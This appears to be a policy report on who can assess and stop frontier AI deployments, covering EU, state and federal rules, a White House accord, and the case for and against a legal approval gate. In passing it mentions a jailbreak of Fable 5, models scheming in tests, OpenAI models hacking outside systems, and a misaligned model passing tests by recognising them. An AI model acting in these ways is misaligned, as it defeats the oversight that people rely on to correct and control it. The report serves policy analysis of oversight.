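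Even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than malicious ones, because most requests are harmless. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a filter catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. In a million requests it would stop 99 malicious ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, or roughly 100 harmless requests for each malicious one. In August Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology safeguards so that the system switched to a weaker model about 85% less often after biology questions. A cut of that size in wrongful blocks would lower the ratio in the example to about 15 to one. Whether that ratio is acceptable depends on the harm prevented. Interrupting 15 homework questions is reasonable if it stops one attempt at a weapon, but excessive if it only stops a prank.

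Companies can also impose restrictions that users would never agree to. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes how Anthropic at first planned to weaken Fable 5's help with developing frontier AI models in a narrow set of cases, without telling the user. It reversed course within 48 hours after an angry reaction. The episode supports the critics' complaint about decisions made in private, but it also shows that a restriction is easier to correct once people know about it.

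To change the critics' minds, repair records from Project Glasswing would need to show that the partners fixed most of the serious flaws before comparable models became widely available, and that the repairs reached organisations outside the consortium. If most of the flaws were still unfixed when attackers got comparable models, supporters of restriction would have to explain what the delay had achieved.

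## Rules, pledges and the power to stop a deployment

Experts can object to a release, but whether anyone can stop it depends on the law and on what companies have promised. Most current rules require developers to publish or share information, but few give anyone outside the company the power to act on it.

| Rule or pledge | Who is assessed | By whom | When | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
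| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable models on the EU market | The developer; outside evaluators, for companies that signed the code; the European Commission if it chooses | Before and after launch | The Commission can require changes or withdrawal, and fine the company |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | The developer | At launch, plus regular reports on internal use | Fines for breaking the rules, not for having a dangerous model |
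| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The developer | Similar to California | Fines for breaking the rules |
| US order of June 2, 2026 | Developers that volunteer a model with strong hacking ability | Federal agencies | Before release | No formal consequence |
| Agreements with the US center | Companies that signed | The center | Before and after launch | No formal consequence |
| White House accord | Six companies | An internal team and an external auditor | During training and deployment | A board committee should see that the company fixes the problem |

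### Europe

The EU AI Act is the only law in the table that lets a regulator take a frontier model off the market because it is too risky. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the law presumes a model has once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate these models, in addition to their own tests.

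A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The first exemption makes sense for small updates, but the developer makes the comparison itself. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

The code entitles evaluators to "appropriate" access, which Charnock and colleagues explain can mean current "best practice", the "state of the art" or something "more innovative". They match these terms to their three access levels, but this is their own proposal, so a company could still argue that a few weeks of access to a model's outputs is enough.

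Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before it had these powers, the Commission had to negotiate for access. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that the Commission obtained access to Claude Mythos through an agreement with Anthropic.

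The powers are four months old, so nobody yet knows how readily the Commission will use them. The Act targets models on the EU market, and it is unclear how far it covers a model that a company uses only in its own offices in California.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part, though they can comply by stating that none did.

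Unlike most rules, SB 53 covers internal deployment, by requiring developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own use of models. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation but cannot block a launch.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped that rule and brought the act close to California's law. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

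### The federal review

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

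Under the order's text, the 30 days come before a model's release to "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The public may therefore wait longer than the month that news reports generally described. The benchmark covers only hacking, so the ability to help someone make a biological virus would not qualify a model for review.

The order states that it creates no mandatory licence. But *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that a mandatory system would first need a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities.

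In August officials completed a detailed framework for the review and showed it to leading companies, but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) pieces together its contents from people familiar with the process and other press reports. The framework apparently covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. Under the framework, companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch. Open-weight models appear to be left out, although nobody can recall them after release.

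One reported provision would limit employees' access to a model during the review. Nolan interprets "employees" as the developer's own staff. If so, this would be a rare case of the US government restricting internal deployment, though it would last only a month and apply only to companies that volunteer. The framework was still secret in October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect the UK institute's pre-launch tests.

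The US center also has its own testing agreements, including ones with OpenAI and Anthropic that date from 2024. *The Washington-Silicon Valley Accord* (2026), a blog post by therustproof, reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The center has no legal power to refuse a release, so the post overstates its role by calling it a "federal gatekeeper".

The government has nevertheless restricted access to models. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that the administration wanted to approve access customer by customer. OpenAI complied but, according to Stratfor's *Laissez Faire Licensing*, objected to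 making such a process the long-term norm.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, even though no single one does. This fairly describes their effect, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, but the legal basis for licensing is much weaker. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that when the White House applied pressure over Mythos, the government had no specific authority to block a deployment and no concrete threshold for doing so. Just Security adds that mandatory licensing would need an existing statute or a new law.

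### Bills in Congress

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a House discussion draft, would have the government license private "independent verification organizations". These auditors would check whether a frontier developer follows the law and whether its precautions are adequate, which neither state law requires.

Under the draft, precautions would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A model with $20 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage could pass, because the expected damage is $10 billion. Auditors would have to estimate both the benefits and the expected damage, and their estimate of the damage could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The draft also defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, which leaves out internal use.

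According to Pillsbury (2026), the draft would temporarily override certain state AI laws, so it would improve outside assessment only if the federal audits were more useful than the state rules they replaced. Trahan has since co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. The Center for American Progress cites that bill and an AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address the problem. As of early December, there was no public sign that Congress had passed any of the three.

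### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the term Trump has adopted for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

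The companies agreed to set up four layers of control and audit:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
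3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. The accord creates no legal duty but allows for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start".

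The accord covers training, which most launch rules do not, and under its last layer, bad news goes to people who can overrule the chief executive. It originally had no dates, but Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
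|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

A company can meet the auditor deadline just by signing a contract, because the audit itself has no completion date. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is also no penalty for missing a deadline. The published commitments do not specify how much access the auditor gets or what level of assurance the audit must reach. If a company hires its auditor on December 31 and its board committee meets a month later, the directors may have little more than a work plan to review.

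The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House saying the auditor will "monitor model safety". Under the accord, the auditor has the narrower job of assessing the company's controls, which could all work as designed and still be too weak for the model.

### Who can stop a deployment today

| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
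| Executives | Stop a release, internal use or a training run at any time | Their company bears the cost while rivals continue |
| The board | Overrule or replace the chief executive | Directors depend on what others report to them |
| European Commission | Restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | Little clear power over internal use elsewhere |
| US government | Impose export controls; put pressure on a company | No general law for blocking a release |
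| California and New York | Seek fines | Cannot hold back a launch |
| Outside assessors | Publish, or go to the board if their terms allow it | Cannot order anything |

Some boards have more specific powers. Since 2024, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has had the authority to delay a launch over safety concerns. But when an American company uses a model only internally, the decision to stop that use rests almost entirely with the company.

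Executives do sometimes stop a deployment. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough. It had also limited internal use of one model while it improved its monitoring. Johnson says the six-week delay affects a release, but TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), says it affects the initial training of the next model. The two delays seem to be separate decisions.

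### Outside findings that changed a release

The clearest case of an outside finding that stopped a deployment is Fable 5. RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) says the US export controls on the model reportedly followed Amazon's report of a jailbreak. The controls covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). Anthropic announced on June 30 that the government had lifted the controls, in a notice reproduced by Willison (2026). Access began to return on July 1, after the models had been offline for 19 days.

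In this case, an outside finding stopped a release through an export law, although no published standard defined what counted as too dangerous.

GPT-5.6 is a weaker example. On July 8, the government cleared it for a broad launch, 12 days after the limited preview began. Officials had seen its abilities in advance but published no test result that explained the delay.

More often, an outside finding leads the developer to change a model's safeguards but not to stop the launch. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after the UK institute broke them, and it adopted some of the outside reviewers' recommendations for gpt-oss. Apollo Research advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic released a later version that schemed less in some tests. Anthropic would probably have kept training the model anyway, so Apollo's advice may not be why it released a later version.

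No assessor in these cases had the power to decide. Amazon's finding stopped a deployment because the government acted on it. If a company and its government both ignored a finding, the assessor could only publish it.

### The case for a legal gate

A legal gate would bar a developer from deploying a model until someone outside the company had approved it. The main argument for one is that a developer gains most of the benefit of a launch but bears only part of the harm. Suppose launching a month early is worth $500 million to a company, but waiting would prevent $2 billion in expected harm. If lawsuits and lost customers would cost the company a tenth of that $2 billion, it saves only $200 million by waiting, so it will launch early even though society as a whole would be better off if it waited.

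Competition makes this worse, because a company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. A gate that applied to every company would remove much of that disadvantage. In his November essay, Amodei was more enthusiastic about pausing training than about limiting computing power for research, because a pause would give companies a reason to develop better safeguards. He suggested that Congress could let the US center decide when a pause is warranted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable.

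Self-regulation also depends on executives listening to their own staff. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. He also reports that Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". This suggests that Altman too sees a risk that investors could influence those decisions.

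### The case against, and some replies

Rules that require approval before deployment depend on tests, and the tests are immature, so regulators might block a safe model, or approve a dangerous one and give the public false confidence. This is a strong objection to any rule that a model must pass an alignment test, because a misaligned model may pass if it recognises the test. It is a much weaker objection to a rule based on things outsiders can check, such as whether monitors cover every run and whether someone has retested the safeguards since the last repair. Developers also rely on immature tests when they approve their own models, so leaving the decision to them doesn't avoid the problem.

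Delay does harm, especially to defenders. The best open models have recently matched the hacking ability of closed ones within four to seven months. A 30-day review would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that time, and under the June order even trusted partners have to wait. The obvious remedy is to run the review alongside the developer's own tests and give defenders early access. Regulators could also exempt small updates, though they would need to define "small" better than by relying on the developer's own judgement.

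Sharing an unreleased model with the government creates another place from which it could leak. The June order calls for protection against insiders and theft, and the reported framework adds high-security facilities and detailed access logs. Officials could often avoid most of the danger by testing the model on the developer's servers. A harder problem is that the NSA, which decides which models qualify, also conducts hacking operations and might want to use the models' abilities. According to Nolan, Trahan has argued for a civilian agency so that the public can see and question its decisions.

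The largest companies could also shape a gate's rules to suit themselves. In a September letter to Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups warned that a framework shared only with those companies could allow this and disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. Officials could also abuse a gate by holding back a company they are in dispute with. The current informal system lacks published standards and a right to challenge a refusal in court, which would make both kinds of abuse harder. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to provide these safeguards.
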